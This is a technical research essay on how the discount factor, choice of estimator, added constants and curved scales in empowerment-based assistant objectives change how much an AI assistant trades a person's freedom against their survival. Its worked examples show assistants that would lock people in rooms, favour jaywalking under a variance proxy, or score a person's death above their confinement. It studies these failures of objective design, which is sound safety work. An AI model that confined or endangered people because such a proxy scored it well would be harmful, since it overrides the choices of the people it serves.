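The discount has a strong effect here, although it made no difference earlier for the same immediate danger. The restriction now falls entirely in the near future, while the benefit of survival extends into the distant future, so a lower γ gives the restriction more weight relative to survival. For small risks, the longest confinement the assistant would accept is roughly p times the average look-ahead. To remove a risk of one in a thousand, it would lock the person in for 10 steps at γ = 0.9999, but not for even one step at γ = 0.99.

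E does not appear in the threshold, so the number of outcomes does not affect it. Adding 33 light switches to the world description made the assistant lock the door under a fixed horizon, but it would change nothing here. The number of outcomes does matter if the confinement is partial. Someone confined to the workshop for 100 steps keeps 6 of their 10 bits, so each threshold falls to 40 percent of its value in the table. At γ = 0.999, the assistant would lock the workshop to remove a risk above 3.8 percent. If the 33 switches also work inside the workshop, the person keeps 39 of 43 bits, and the threshold falls to about 0.9 percent.

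Temporary confinement does not lower a fixed-horizon measure of the end state as long as the person has time to reach every place afterwards. Each confined step does lower the discounted sum, but as γ approaches 1 this loss becomes negligible compared with the value the sum assigns to a survivor's endless future.

The effect is most extreme when a temporary confinement ends a lasting hazard. Suppose workers can repair the source of the fumes, but the person must stay locked in, with no influence, until they finish. The assistant would accept a repair of up to 9 steps at γ = 0.99, 692 steps at γ = 0.999, and about 24,000 steps at γ = 0.9999. A person who stayed in the fumes would live for an average of 1,000 steps, so at γ = 0.9999 the assistant would confine them for up to about 24 times that long, because the calculation includes no other cause of death. Adding the incurable illness from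 before lowers the limit at γ = 0.9999 to about 590 steps.

If the fumes return at full strength when the person comes out, total confinement is not worthwhile at any γ below 1. It would use up a step and return the person to the same position one step later, when the discount makes that position worth less.

Resetting the world after a fixed number of steps also limits how much confinement an assistant will accept. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a confinement of 100 steps takes up a tenth of the time, so at γ = 0.9999 its threshold is about 10 percent, compared with 1 percent when the sum has no end. An assistant trained in short episodes may therefore appear to value freedom more than it would with the same objective in continuous use.

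### When one discount counts survival twice

So far, γ has affected only the sum over time. The objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers and colleagues, also uses it to draw the future state, s₊, over which it measures influence. The state k steps ahead has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, and the full objective is

Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s₊ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t and sₜ is the state in which they take it. Survival affects the objective in two ways. If the person dies before step t, the term for that step drops out, and if they die between step t and the sampled state, the action no longer influences that state.

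The combined effect is easy to calculate if the person's current action has the same influence, E bits, on the state at every delay for as long as they live. The chance that they outlive the sampled delay is

S̄ = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γq)

Milosevic and colleagues use an average of this kind in their survival constraint, which sets a minimum for the chance of surviving to a random time drawn with γ. By the erasure argument, each measurement is worth S̄E. Summing over steps at which the person may already be dead multiplies the total by S̄ a second time:

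V = S̄² × E / (1 − γ)

The assistant would therefore give up a share 1 − S̄² of the bits. For a lasting hazard of 0.001, that share is 1.8 percent at γ = 0.9, 17 percent at 0.99, 75 percent at 0.999 and 99 percent at 0.9999. At γ = 0.99, the assistant would accept as few as 311 safe outcomes in place of 1,024. If only the sum were discounted, the minimum would be 548. Because γ affects both factors, lowering it reduces protective pressure faster than in an objective that discounts once.

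An action's influence usually varies with the delay. If a person steps to the left and soon walks back, the step affects only the next few states, which they will almost certainly live to see. Survival then has little effect on the measurement, and the share is close to that for a single discount. If the action matters only much later, as planting a tree does, the person is less likely to be alive by then, and survival has more weight than S̄² implies. Although a real tree would still be there, the example follows these models in assuming that a dead person's actions leave no trace.

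An immediate one-off danger counts only once. Anyone who survives it faces no further risk, so none of the later measurements includes it, and the share is still p. A danger d steps ahead does enter the earlier measurements. With equal influence at every delay and a permanent restriction imposed now, the share is

p × γᵈ × (1 + d(1 − γ))

The last factor comes from measuring ahead. At γ = 0.99, a danger 100 steps away has 73 percent of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 37 percent when the discount applies only to the sum.

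Designers can use one discount factor to measure influence over the future and another to plan. Myers and colleagues tested a version that measured influence as before but set the planning discount to zero, so it chose whichever action scored highest at the current step. It did much worse than their standard version, which planned with γ = 0.9. They proved that their objective is linked to the person's own rewards only for γ sufficiently close to 1, where survival also has the most weight.

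If the measuring and planning discounts differ, the surviving share is the product of two factors, one for each discount. If an action has equal influence at every delay, measuring at 0.9 and planning at 0.999 gives the same weight against a lasting hazard as the reverse, and the assistant would give up about half the bits either way. The two settings differ for temporary confinement. An action taken in total confinement has no influence at any delay, so only the planning discount determines how long the assistant would lock the person in.

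Ji and colleagues apply the same double discount to an agent's potential empowerment, but they measure the influence of a whole way of behaving, which they call a skill, instead of a single action. If an assistant used this measure for a person, confinement would reduce their measured empowerment less. While confined, the person can still choose among skills that will lead to different places after their release, and the measure counts that influence. The threshold for 100 steps of total confinement falls from 63 to about 27 percent at γ = 0.99, and from 9.5 to about 0.5 percent at γ = 0.999.

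Changing γ also changes where empowerment is highest. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in small grids, each divided in two by a wall with a door. At γ = 0.5, the highest values were at the door in one grid but in the middle of each part in another. At γ = 0.95, the highest values were near the door, wherever it was, because an agent there could quickly reach either side. An assistant with a lower γ might therefore be less protective but also less inclined to keep people near the passages between places.

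### Separate discounts for goals and for planning

Heitzig and Potham call their measurement discount γ_h and their planning discount γ_r. A person's capability to attain a goal is the probability of attaining it, multiplied by γ_h once for each step it takes. To calculate the person's power, they raise each of these capabilities to an exponent (they recommend 2), add the results, and take the logarithm of the sum.

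If all of a person's goals are equally far away, γ_h does not affect how much a hazard lowers their power. If the goals are 100 steps away, a hazard of 0.001 per step multiplies every capability by 0.905, which lowers the person's power by 0.29 bits whether they have ten goals or a million. Under channel capacity, by contrast, a person with more outcomes loses more bits.

When goals lie at different distances, γ_h affects how much each contributes to a person's power. Suppose a person could attain any of 10 goals in 10 steps and any of 1,000 goals in 500 steps, and faces a hazard of 0.001 per step. At γ_h = 0.999, most of their power comes from the distant goals, and the hazard reduces it by 1.38 bits. At γ_h = 0.99, the distant goals contribute almost nothing, and the hazard reduces their power by 0.03 bits. A lower γ_h therefore reduces the weight of survival indirectly, by making power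 depend more on goals that a person can attain with little exposure to the hazard.

A lower γ_r gives relatively more weight to the power people have in the near term. The shares calculated above for a plain discounted sum do not apply directly here, because Heitzig and Potham add up power over time on a nonlinear scale. At γ_r = 0, the robot considers only the person's power in the state it is about to bring about. The future still counts, because that power depends on goals the person has yet to attain, discounted by γ_h. A danger that could kill the person before they reach those goals therefore still lowers the score.

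Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a robot with γ_r = 0 delays a person in order to protect them. The danger is a mistaken order that cannot be undone, not death. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, but at each step they give the wrong answer with probability ε. The robot chooses a number k and commits to acting only after the person has given the same answer k times in a row, counting the original order. If the answers differ, the process starts again. The person's capability to get what they want is

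γ_hᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γ_hᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

The numerator is the discounted chance that the person gives the right answer k times. The denominator accounts for rounds that end in disagreement and lead to another attempt. A larger k makes a wrong result less likely but takes more time, and γ_h determines how heavily that time is discounted.

With γ_h = 0.99 and an error rate of 10 percent, the capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The best choice is therefore two rounds, the order and one confirmation. This reduces the chance that the robot does the wrong thing from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent. A second confirmation would reduce it to about 0.14 percent, but the extra delay would lower capability by more than the reduction in errors would raise it.

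The best number of rounds increases with γ_h. At the same error rate, the formula gives three rounds at γ_h = 0.999 and four at 0.9999, while below about 0.936 the robot obeys immediately. The trade resembles the one in temporary confinement, where a more patient assistant also accepted a longer delay to avoid something irreversible. But here the patience comes entirely from the measurement discount, so setting γ_r to zero does not remove it.

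At γ_h = 0.99, the best number of rounds of questions rises from one at an error rate of 1 percent to three at 30 percent, then falls to two at 48 percent. When the person is wrong almost half the time, they often fail to confirm a correct order, and each failure sends them back to the beginning. Heitzig and Potham contrast this with a robot that maximizes channel capacity, which would have no reason to ask because capacity does not account for human mistakes. They expect a robot using the discounted measure of Myers and colleagues to obey right away.

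## How each estimator of empowerment treats death

An assistant rarely uses exact empowerment. It uses an estimator, a procedure that computes or approximates empowerment, and most estimators replace channel capacity with something easier to compute. The choice of estimator can change the weight of survival as much as the horizon does. Suppose a person has 1,024 outcomes and a 0.001 chance of dying at each step. With some estimators, an assistant looking 100 steps ahead would give up almost half of those outcomes to remove that risk. With others it would give up few or none, and with one the risk can raise the person's score. The figures below are illustrative unless they come from a named paper.

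### Channel capacity and random actions

Jung and colleagues compute capacity with the standard Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. In each round, it measures how much each sequence's result differs from the average result, then shifts probability toward the sequences with the most distinctive results. It stops when the estimate hardly changes. A method that needs less computation keeps the equal probabilities and calculates the mutual information once, which gives the value for a person who acts at random.

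If all outcomes are equally likely and the risk of death doesn't depend on what the person does, both methods give S log₂ N. They differ when the person can avoid dying. The small world from Jung and colleagues' paper, described earlier, shows how the gap grows with the horizon. These are their results for the two states that are not absorbing, converted to bits:

| Horizon (steps) | State 1, random actions | State 1, capacity | State 2, random actions | State 2, capacity |
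|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.01 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

At five steps, states 1 and 2 have almost equal capacity, but the random-action value of state 1 is more than twice that of state 2.

The figures for state 2 match a simple case to within rounding. A person walks down a corridor where one of two actions is fatal at every step, so only one of the 2ⁿ possible action sequences leaves them alive after n steps. Capacity is 1 bit at any horizon because they can choose between two distinguishable results, death and the far end. If they act at random, they survive with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the mutual information is the entropy of whether they survive, which falls to about 0.011 bits at ten steps.

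In the ten-step corridor, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm converges after one round. It puts half of the probability on the surviving sequence and spreads the other half over the 1,023 fatal ones. A person who chose actions from this distribution would die half the time, but this doesn't lower the empowerment score. Du and colleagues note that the distribution is used only to compute empowerment, not to generate behavior.

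If an assistant blocks the fatal actions, the person has only one possible outcome left, so their empowerment is 0 bits. Blocking lowers empowerment by 1 bit when it is measured as capacity, but by only 0.011 bits when it is measured under random actions, a loss that almost any later benefit would outweigh.

The difference is larger when the person has more options. Suppose a person on a ledge has ten possible moves at each step, one of which takes them over the edge, and every sequence of safe moves leads to a different state. After ten steps they could be in any of about 3.5 billion living states, so capacity is 31.7 bits. A random sequence avoids the edge only 35 percent of the time, and the random-action value is about 12 bits. An assistant using the random-action value would accept a safe room with about 4,000 outcomes in exchange for the ledge, whereas one using capacity would require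 about 3.5 billion. Extending the horizon to 100 steps raises capacity to 317 bits but lowers the random-action value to less than 0.01 bits, almost as low as the value for death.

Calculating capacity takes a lot of computation long before the horizon reaches 100 steps. The version of the algorithm that Jung and colleagues use for continuous worlds compares every pair of action sequences in each round. With two actions, twenty steps already give about a trillion pairs.

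Their learned model of the world could also miss rare deaths. It predicts each next state as a bell curve and uses only the mean of that curve to make the next prediction. They say this tends to underestimate the spread of results, but that the error is negligible over the short horizons they used. Even so, a small chance of dying along the way could disappear entirely, because each prediction would start from an average state in which the person is alive.

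### Guessing the action from the result

Another way to avoid comparing every pair of sequences is to train a neural network to guess what the agent did from where it ended up. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, used this method to control simulated physical systems, including a pendulum. They measured the agent's own empowerment, but the same calculation could apply to a person. The score is the average of

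log₂ [ q(action | start, end) / ω(action) ]

Here q is the probability that the network gives to the action taken, and ω is the probability with which the agent chose it. Training adjusts both to maximize the average. An imperfect network can only make the result too low, so the method gives a lower bound on capacity.

With a perfect network, this estimator treats an unavoidable death exactly as capacity does. If the person is alive at the end, the network identifies which of the 1,024 options they chose, which contributes 10 bits. If they are dead, the end state contains no information about their choice. The network can then do no better than repeat ω, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The average is again S × 10 bits.

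The network's errors about death can make the assistant more protective. Suppose the network has seen few deaths and, when one occurs, gives the true sequence only 1/32 of the probability that ω gave it. Each death then contributes −5 bits instead of 0. At a hazard of 0.001, this lowers the score over 100 steps from 9.05 to 8.57 bits, so the assistant would accept a safe place with 380 outcomes instead of requiring 529. Over 1,000 steps the score is about 0.5 bits, so the assistant would prefer any safe place with two outcomes. Training should reduce this error, but more slowly if deaths are rare in the sample.

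The network's estimate can also be wrong while the person is alive. Guessing an action is probably harder in a complex building than in a small room, so the estimate may fall further below the true value when the person is free to move around the building. An assistant comparing the two situations would then underestimate how much empowerment the person loses when it locks them in the room, even if it handled death correctly.

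Karl and colleagues usually measure influence over the next state and then add up the scores over T steps without a discount. They can change T without estimating empowerment again. A slow hazard barely changes a one-step score, so almost all of its effect comes from the sum. An assistant would give up 5 percent of a person's bits to remove a lasting hazard of 0.001 per step at T = 100, and 37 percent at T = 1,000. Measuring influence directly over those horizons gives 10 and 63 percent. They also describe a version that measures influence over n steps, so each score reflects the chance of death over those n steps.

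### Counting different end states

In their gridworld, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories, counted the distinct final states of the person and the movable blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. Nobody could die there. If we added death as a single end state, it would count once, whether one trajectory or 500 ended in it.

A small risk of death can therefore raise the score slightly. For a person with 1,024 equally likely outcomes and no risk of death, 1,000 samples include about 638.5 distinct outcomes on average. With a one-off 1-in-1,000 risk of death, the average rises to about 638.8. This happens because death counts as an additional outcome, while the few samples that end in death would mostly have repeated outcomes already found.

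Larger risks lower the count, but much less than they lower capacity. At a hazard of 0.001 per step, the samples contain about 602 end states at a horizon of 100 steps and 310 at 1,000 steps, including death. Using the count, the assistant would accept about 890 safe outcomes at 100 steps and 325 at 1,000, compared with 529 and 13 using capacity.

In a smaller world, the risk of death barely lowers the count-based score. If the person has 100 possible outcomes, 1,000 samples find nearly all of them even when most of the samples end in death. At a horizon of 1,000 steps, the person has a 63 percent chance of dying, yet the score falls only from 6.64 to 6.62 bits. An assistant maximizing capacity would accept about five safe outcomes in place of the 100 risky ones, while an assistant maximizing the count would need 98 or 99.

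When the world has far more outcomes than the estimator has samples, counting makes the assistant more protective than capacity does. With 1,000 samples and a million outcomes, the count cannot exceed 1,000, so it barely changes if the assistant takes most of the outcomes away. A 10 percent chance of death removes about a tenth of the samples. At a hazard of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, an assistant that maximizes the count would accept about 5,000 safe outcomes in place of the million, while one that maximizes capacity would require about 268,000. Whether counting is more or less protective than capacity thus depends on the ratio of samples to outcomes. Raising the number of samples to get a better count will weaken the pressure to protect people from risks they cannot avoid.

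When the person could avoid death, the count depends on whether a random trajectory happens to avoid it. In the ten-step corridor, 1,000 samples have a 62 percent chance of including the single surviving trajectory. The estimate is 1 bit if they include it and 0 otherwise. At twenty steps, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent, so the corridor almost always scores the same as death.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues observed that its sampling method seemed to apply only to deterministic environments. The arithmetic supports this concern. Counting reachable places works for the simulated lava described earlier, because a place covered by lava can't be reached and drops out of the count. It fails when a danger leaves every place reachable but makes the agent less likely to arrive alive.

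### Variance of end states

Counting does not work when positions are continuous, because no two trajectories end at exactly the same point. For a simulated lunar lander, Du and colleagues therefore measured the variance of final positions over 10 simulated trajectories with randomly chosen actions. They used this variance in place of empowerment, without taking its logarithm.

A reviewer asked what would happen if a wheelchair used this measure to empower the person in it. On a pedestrian crossing, the person almost certainly reaches the other side. If they jaywalk, many different things can happen, so the variance may be higher.

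A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the survivors end up spread around a point on the far side of the street with variance σ², and everyone who dies ends up at one point in the road, a distance D from the survivors' average position. If the survival probability is S, the variance is

Sσ² + S(1 − S)D²

The score is the sum of two terms. The first measures the spread among the survivors, and the second comes from the distance between the living and the dead. If the survivors' positions have a variance of 1 square meter and anyone who dies ends up 4 meters from the survivors' average position, the score is 1 when everyone crosses safely and 2.34 when one person in ten dies.

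The score rises with the chance of death, peaks at about 4.5 when that chance is 47 percent, and falls back to 1 only at 94 percent. At any risk below 94 percent, an assistant maximizing this score would send the person into traffic rather than to the crossing. A small chance of death lowers the score only if D is smaller than σ, so that the dead lie within the normal spread of the living.

A longer horizon gives a constant hazard more time to act, which at first raises the score further. With the same distances and a hazard of 0.001 per step, the score is 2.3 at 100 steps and 4.1 at 1,000 steps, and it stays above the safe value for almost 2,800 steps. But random movement usually spreads people out over time, which increases σ². If σ exceeds D by the end of the horizon, the hazard lowers the score instead.

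These are averages over many estimates, and each estimate uses only 10 rollouts. If the risk of death is 1 percent per rollout, about nine estimates in ten include no death and look the same as estimates for a safe place, while the tenth is much higher. Measuring distance in centimeters instead of meters also multiplies the variance by 10,000, so the coefficient that balances it against the assistant's other rewards has to change by the same factor.

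Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes equal noise in all states and is sensitive to noise that varies between them. A danger present in only some places is one example of such noise. They had tested the proxy on a pendulum, where it was highest at the upright position, as true empowerment is. A pendulum that falls over can swing up again, so this test provides little evidence about how the proxy treats death. In the lander game, the assistant's ordinary reward depended on landing successfully, which gave it a reason to avoid crashes regardless of the variance. Another reviewer asked whether environments with hazards or obstacles would be harder, since in both of the paper's tasks having more reachable states directly improved the chance of reaching the goal.

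### Learning from how a person behaves

The estimators above model what a person could do, or what they would do at random. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues instead estimate effective empowerment from records of a person and an assistant acting together. They use contrastive learning, which trains neural networks to match each moment in the records with a state that followed it and to distinguish that state from states that followed other moments.

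One network makes the match knowing the person's action, and another makes it without knowing the action. The difference between their scores estimates, up to a constant, how much more likely the action made the later state:

log₂ [ P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state) ]

The average of this term over the record is the mutual information between the person's actions and the future. If a death is unrelated to the person's action, the two probabilities are equal and the term is 0, as with the other information measures.

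If an action causes the death, the score depends on how often the person takes it. In one step of the fatal corridor, with influence measured on the next state, a person who always takes the safe action scores 0 bits, as does anyone who never varies their action. The average score is 0.08 bits for someone who takes the fatal action one time in a hundred, 0.47 bits for one time in ten, and 1 bit for someone who chooses at random. In the one-in-a-hundred case, a fatal step scores 6.6 bits and a safe step scores 0.01.

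The sum over time does not fully correct this. With a planning discount of 0.9 and an endless corridor, a person who takes the fatal action one time in ten scores about 2.5 bits in total, although they live for only ten steps on average. A person who never takes it scores zero. The ranking reverses if both also choose evenly among eight safe actions with different results. The person who avoids the fatal action then scores 30 bits, and the one who sometimes takes it scores about 17.

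An assistant trained with a very careful person may therefore treat leaving them beside a lethal drop as harmless. That would be reasonable if the person stays careful, but not if the assistant later serves someone less careful. Myers and colleagues tested their method only with simulated people, and say that real people may behave differently.

The estimate also depends on whether anyone dies in the recorded data. At a hazard of 0.001 per step, a record of 1,000 steps has a 37 percent chance of containing no deaths. At a hazard of one in a million, even a record of 100,000 steps has a 90 percent chance of containing none. Without examples of death, the networks have no basis for predicting it, and the assistant may value the person's future as if they could not die. It would then give up nothing to remove the hazard. Myers and colleagues list their assistant's need to learn by trial and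 error as a limitation. For lethal dangers, the deaths it learns from would have to occur in simulation or in someone else's records.

Raising γ lengthens the look-ahead, which gives the networks more examples of death to learn from, provided the record continues after the person dies. At a hazard of 0.001, the person is dead in about 1 percent of the later states used for training when γ = 0.9, and in about 50 percent when γ = 0.999.

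### The probability of attaining goals

Heitzig and Potham don't measure information. As described earlier, they calculate a person's power from C, the discounted probability of attaining each goal:

log₂ Σ C^ζ

Here ζ is the reliability exponent. Suppose a person has N goals and would surely attain each one at the end of the horizon if they lived. An unavoidable risk of death multiplies each C by S. With ζ = 2 and without discounting, the sum is N × S², which is the number of safe outcomes the assistant would accept.

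For 1,024 goals and a hazard of 0.001 per step, this gives 838 safe outcomes at 100 steps, compared with 529 for capacity. At 1,000 steps it gives 138, compared with 13. Because the loss in bits doesn't depend on the number of goals, adding the 33 light switches to the description of the workshop would no longer make the assistant lock the door. For small risks, capacity gives survival more weight than this measure does whenever the person has more than about seven outcomes.

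The exponent ζ also sets the weight of survival, though Heitzig and Potham did not choose it with death in mind. They require ζ to be above 1 so that two certain outcomes count for more than two coin tosses, and they favor 2 partly for symmetry. A person who can choose any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, and with ζ = 2, a person whose outcome is left entirely to chance among k has −log₂ k. At 1,000 steps, the assistant would accept 377 safe outcomes if ζ were close to 1 and 51 if it were 3, so a designer who raises ζ to favor reliable choices will also get a more protective assistant.

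This measure uses a model of how people behave when they pursue a goal, so it can include avoidable deaths without assuming that people act at random. Suppose that, in the model, a person trying to reach the far end of the corridor takes the fatal action by mistake in 1 percent of steps. If reaching the end and dying are the only two goals, the person's power is 0.86 bits at ten steps and 0.18 at 100. With mistakes in 0.1 percent of steps, it is 0.99 bits at ten steps and 0.86 at 100. How protective the assistant is then depends on the designer's estimate of human error, which people can at least inspect and compare with accident records.

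Death counts as a goal here because Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one possible goal. This requirement keeps power from falling below 0 bits, but it also means a new way to die can add power. In one of their examples, a person chooses from a menu and makes more mistakes as the menu grows. Suppose, in their formula, that the person is 99 times as likely to press the button they want as any particular other one. With ten safe buttons, the person's power is 3.07 bits. An eleventh button that kills them raises it to 3.18 bits, even though they would press that button by mistake about once in 110 attempts. As with capacity, those deaths count against the new button only when the assistant adds up the person's power over later steps.

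### The estimators compared

The first two columns of figures in the table show how many safe outcomes the assistant would accept in exchange for 1,024 equally likely outcomes that carry an unavoidable hazard of 0.001 per step. They are based on the score of a single state, before any sum over time. For the contrastive estimates, 100 and 1,000 steps are average look-aheads, each action is assumed to have equal influence at every delay, and the corridor figure is for one step.

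| Estimator | Safe outcomes accepted, 100 steps | Safe outcomes accepted, 1,000 steps | Score in the ten-step fatal corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 529 | 13 | 1 bit |
| Mutual information under random actions | 529 | 13 | 0.011 bits |
| Learned lower bound on capacity | 529 or fewer | 13 or fewer | At most 1 bit |
| Count of end states in 1,000 samples | About 890 | About 325 | 1 bit in 62% of estimates, otherwise 0 |
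| Variance of end states (σ² = 1, D = 4) | No trade: danger multiplies the score by 2.3 | No trade: danger multiplies the score by 4.1 | 0 in 99% of estimates from 10 rollouts, if all deaths end at one point |
| Contrastive estimate, deaths in the data | 548 | 32 | 0 bits for a careful person, 1 bit for one who acts at random |
| Contrastive estimate, no deaths in the data | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 bits for a careful person |
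| Goal attainment, exponent 2 | 838 | 138 | 0.86 bits with mistakes in 1% of steps |

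## How end states, added constants and curved scales change the result

A designer who has chosen a horizon, a discount and an estimator must still decide what the assistant counts after a person dies, where to set the score's zero point, and how to add up scores from different times. These decisions can change the weight of survival more than the horizon does. In the baseline case, a person with 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits, faces an immediate one-off risk of death, and the assistant can remove the risk only by permanently halving the person's options, which removes one bit. If the assistant adds up bits and counts zero for every step after death, it halves the options once the risk exceeds 10 percent, whatever its discount. As before, the worked figures are illustrative.

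### Constants that accrue with each step of life

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues note that their estimate of empowerment may be off by a constant, which they say does not affect which behavior is best. This is true of the objective they write down, because it sums over infinitely many steps, so an error of c bits adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's total and leaves the ranking unchanged.

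Adding a constant to each step's reward can change the assistant's choice if the sum ends when the person dies, because the assistant then collects the constant only while the person is alive. In the yardstick case, it compares (1 − p)(10 + c) with 9 + c, and halves the person's options once p exceeds 1/(10 + c). A constant of 10 bits per step lowers the threshold from 10 percent to 5. The last column of the table shows the effect for a lasting hazard of 0.001 per step at γ = 0.99.

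| Constant per living step (bits) | One-off risk at which the assistant halves the options | Safe outcomes accepted to remove the lasting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 20% | 749 |
| 0 | 10% | 548 |
| 10 | 5% | 294 |
| 90 | 1% | 2 |

Without an added constant, an assistant with γ below 1 never accepts permanent total confinement of a person to remove a lasting hazard. With a constant c, it does so if c is larger than E(1 − γ)/(γq), where E is the person's empowerment in bits and q is the hazard. For a person with 10 bits of empowerment and a hazard of 0.001, c must exceed about 101 bits at γ = 0.99, 10 bits at γ = 0.999, and 1 bit at γ = 0.9999.

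The constant can also be negative. If it is below −10 bits, each step the person lives lowers the total, even if their life is unrestricted, and the assistant scores higher if the person dies. Myers and colleagues report that in one gridworld run their estimate soon became positive and stayed so. True mutual information is never negative, so this result makes a large negative constant unlikely but does not rule out a positive one.

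Endings other than death cause the same problem. If an episode stops when the person reaches their goal, a positive constant gives the assistant a reason to delay them. Empowerment can have this effect even without any error, since it is never negative. A fixed episode length does no harm if the steps after a death still count, because every policy then collects the constant the same number of times.

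Milosevic and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their survival-weighted sums, adding a constant κ to every reward raises the normalized discounted return by κ times the probability of surviving to a random time drawn from the distribution that the discount defines.

In the walking experiments, the reward at each step is 1 minus a measure of effort. The 1 would make no difference if the sum of rewards never ended, but here the sum can end, so the 1 rewards the walker for continuing. The researchers could therefore set the weight of a separate survival bonus to zero. When they trained one of the simulated walkers for survival alone, it survived no better and did worse at the task. "Survival" in these experiments means staying within physical limits, so they illustrate the mathematics but do not show how strongly a constant would affect an assistant's treatment of a person.

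A constant can also come from the training algorithm. Myers and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which gives the assistant a bonus at each step for varied behavior. A penalty for departing from random behavior expresses the same incentive. With a fixed set of actions, the bonus and the penalty differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same policy in a sum that never ends. If death ends the sum, the bonus raises the value of each step of life, while the penalty lowers it.

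Milosevic and colleagues call the constant part of the charge a living cost and give an example in which dropping it changes which policy is best. In their experiments, dropping it had no consistent effect. The return of a simulated four-legged robot fell from 2,779 to 1,895, but that of a simulated two-legged runner rose from 2,608 to 2,722.

### A scale on which low power counts most

Heitzig and Potham do not add up bits over time. In their long-term measure, each step adds a cost of

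2^(−ηP)

where P is the current power of everyone the robot serves, in bits, and η sets how steeply the cost rises as power falls. A second parameter, ξ, does the same when the robot combines the power of several people into P. With η = ξ = 1, one person who can surely attain any of N goals adds a cost of 1/N per step. That is 1/1,024 at ten bits, 1/512 at nine and 1 at zero. The robot tries to keep the expected discounted sum of these costs low.

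Heitzig and Potham give no separate rule for a person's death. Suppose that a dead person remains at zero bits forever, and so adds a cost of 1 at every step. The robot then halves the options in the yardstick case if

1/512 < (1 − p)/1,024 + p

This holds for any risk above 1/1,023 (about 0.1 percent), compared with 10 percent on the plain scale. The planning discount cancels on both scales, so changing it would not narrow the gap. The table shows how many safe outcomes the robot would accept in place of 1,024 to remove a one-off risk.

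| One-off risk of death | Plain sum of bits | Curved scale, η = ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,017 | 506 |
| 1% | 955 | 91 |
| 10% | 512 | 10 |
| 50% | 32 | 2 |

At ten bits the cost is already close to zero, so more options can barely lower it, while death raises it to 1. To remove a risk of death p, the robot never needs to leave the person more than about 1/p safe outcomes, however many they have now. If someone has 1,048,576 outcomes and a one-in-a-thousand risk, the robot would accept leaving them with 999. On the plain scale, it would have to leave them with about 1.03 million.

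For a lasting hazard, the curve can outweigh even a large change in the discount. If the hazard of 0.001 per step again barely lowers any single score, then at γ_r = 0.99 the robot would accept 11 safe outcomes in place of 1,024 on the curved scale, compared with 548 on the plain scale. Lowering γ_r to 0.9 raises the curved-scale figure only to 101. Even at γ_r = 0.5, an average look-ahead of two steps, the robot would give up about half of the outcomes to avoid the hazard.

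The scale also makes the result sensitive again to how finely the designer describes the world. Adding the 33 light switches to the workshop did not change how a hazard affected the goal-based measure for a single state, but it does over time. Without the switches, the robot would lock the workshop to remove a one-off risk above 1.5 percent, even though locking it cuts the person's outcomes from 1,024 to 64. If every combination of switch positions counts as a separate goal, the threshold falls to about two in a trillion. This is because the switches bring the penalty for a living person close to zero whether or not the door is locked, while the penalty for a dead person stays at 1. On the plain scale, the threshold falls only from 40 percent to 9 percent.

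Total temporary confinement is an exception. It scores zero bits, as death does, so the curve increases the loss from each equally and the thresholds are the same as on the plain scale. The curve makes partial confinement much more acceptable. At γ_r = 0.999, it lowers the risk that justifies locking someone in the workshop for 100 steps from 3.8 percent to 0.14 percent.

The curve also changes when a robot would restrict a whole group to save one member. Suppose everyone in the group has ten bits, one member will certainly die, and the robot can prevent this only by permanently halving everyone's options. On the curved scale, the robot would halve them in groups of up to about 1,000 people. If it added up everyone's bits instead, it would do so only in groups of fewer than ten.

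Heitzig and Potham chose the curve to discourage the robot from making power very unequal over time, though their axioms for combining power over time also permit a plain sum. They acknowledge that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that each person has minimal rights that gains to others cannot offset.

A designer can reduce the curvature by lowering η. At η = 0.1, the threshold in the yardstick case is 7 percent, and it approaches 10 percent as η approaches zero. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, required η to be above 1 and used 1.1 in a gridworld, which gives a threshold of 0.06 percent. The 2026 version has a further parameter, ρ, for aversion to uncertainty, which the calculations here set to 1. Raising ρ to 2 while keeping η at 1 lowers the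 threshold to about three in a million.

### Death as an ending or as a lasting state

These results depend on a dead person continuing to add penalties to the sum. But Heitzig and Potham's sum stops at terminal states, which have no successors. One of their axioms requires that adding a final state in which everyone has unlimited power leaves the total unchanged, so an ending counts the same as a future of unlimited power.

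If a designer coded a person's death as terminal, the robot would count a penalty of 1 for the death and nothing afterwards. A living person would keep adding small penalties, which could total more than 1 over a long life. The table shows the discounted totals with η = ξ = 1, where lower is better.

| What happens next | γ_r = 0.99 | γ_r = 0.999 | γ_r = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless free life at 10 bits | 0.10 | 0.98 | 9.8 |
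| Endless life in the locked workshop at 6 bits | 1.6 | 16 | 156 |
| Death as a terminal state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Death as a lasting zero-bit state | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

An endless life at constant power P accumulates a penalty of 2^(−ηP)/(1 − γ_r), which exceeds the penalty for a terminal death whenever 1 − γ_r is smaller than 2^(−ηP). For a person with ten bits of power, that happens once γ_r exceeds about 0.999. A person locked in the workshop would score worse than a dead one even at γ_r = 0.99.

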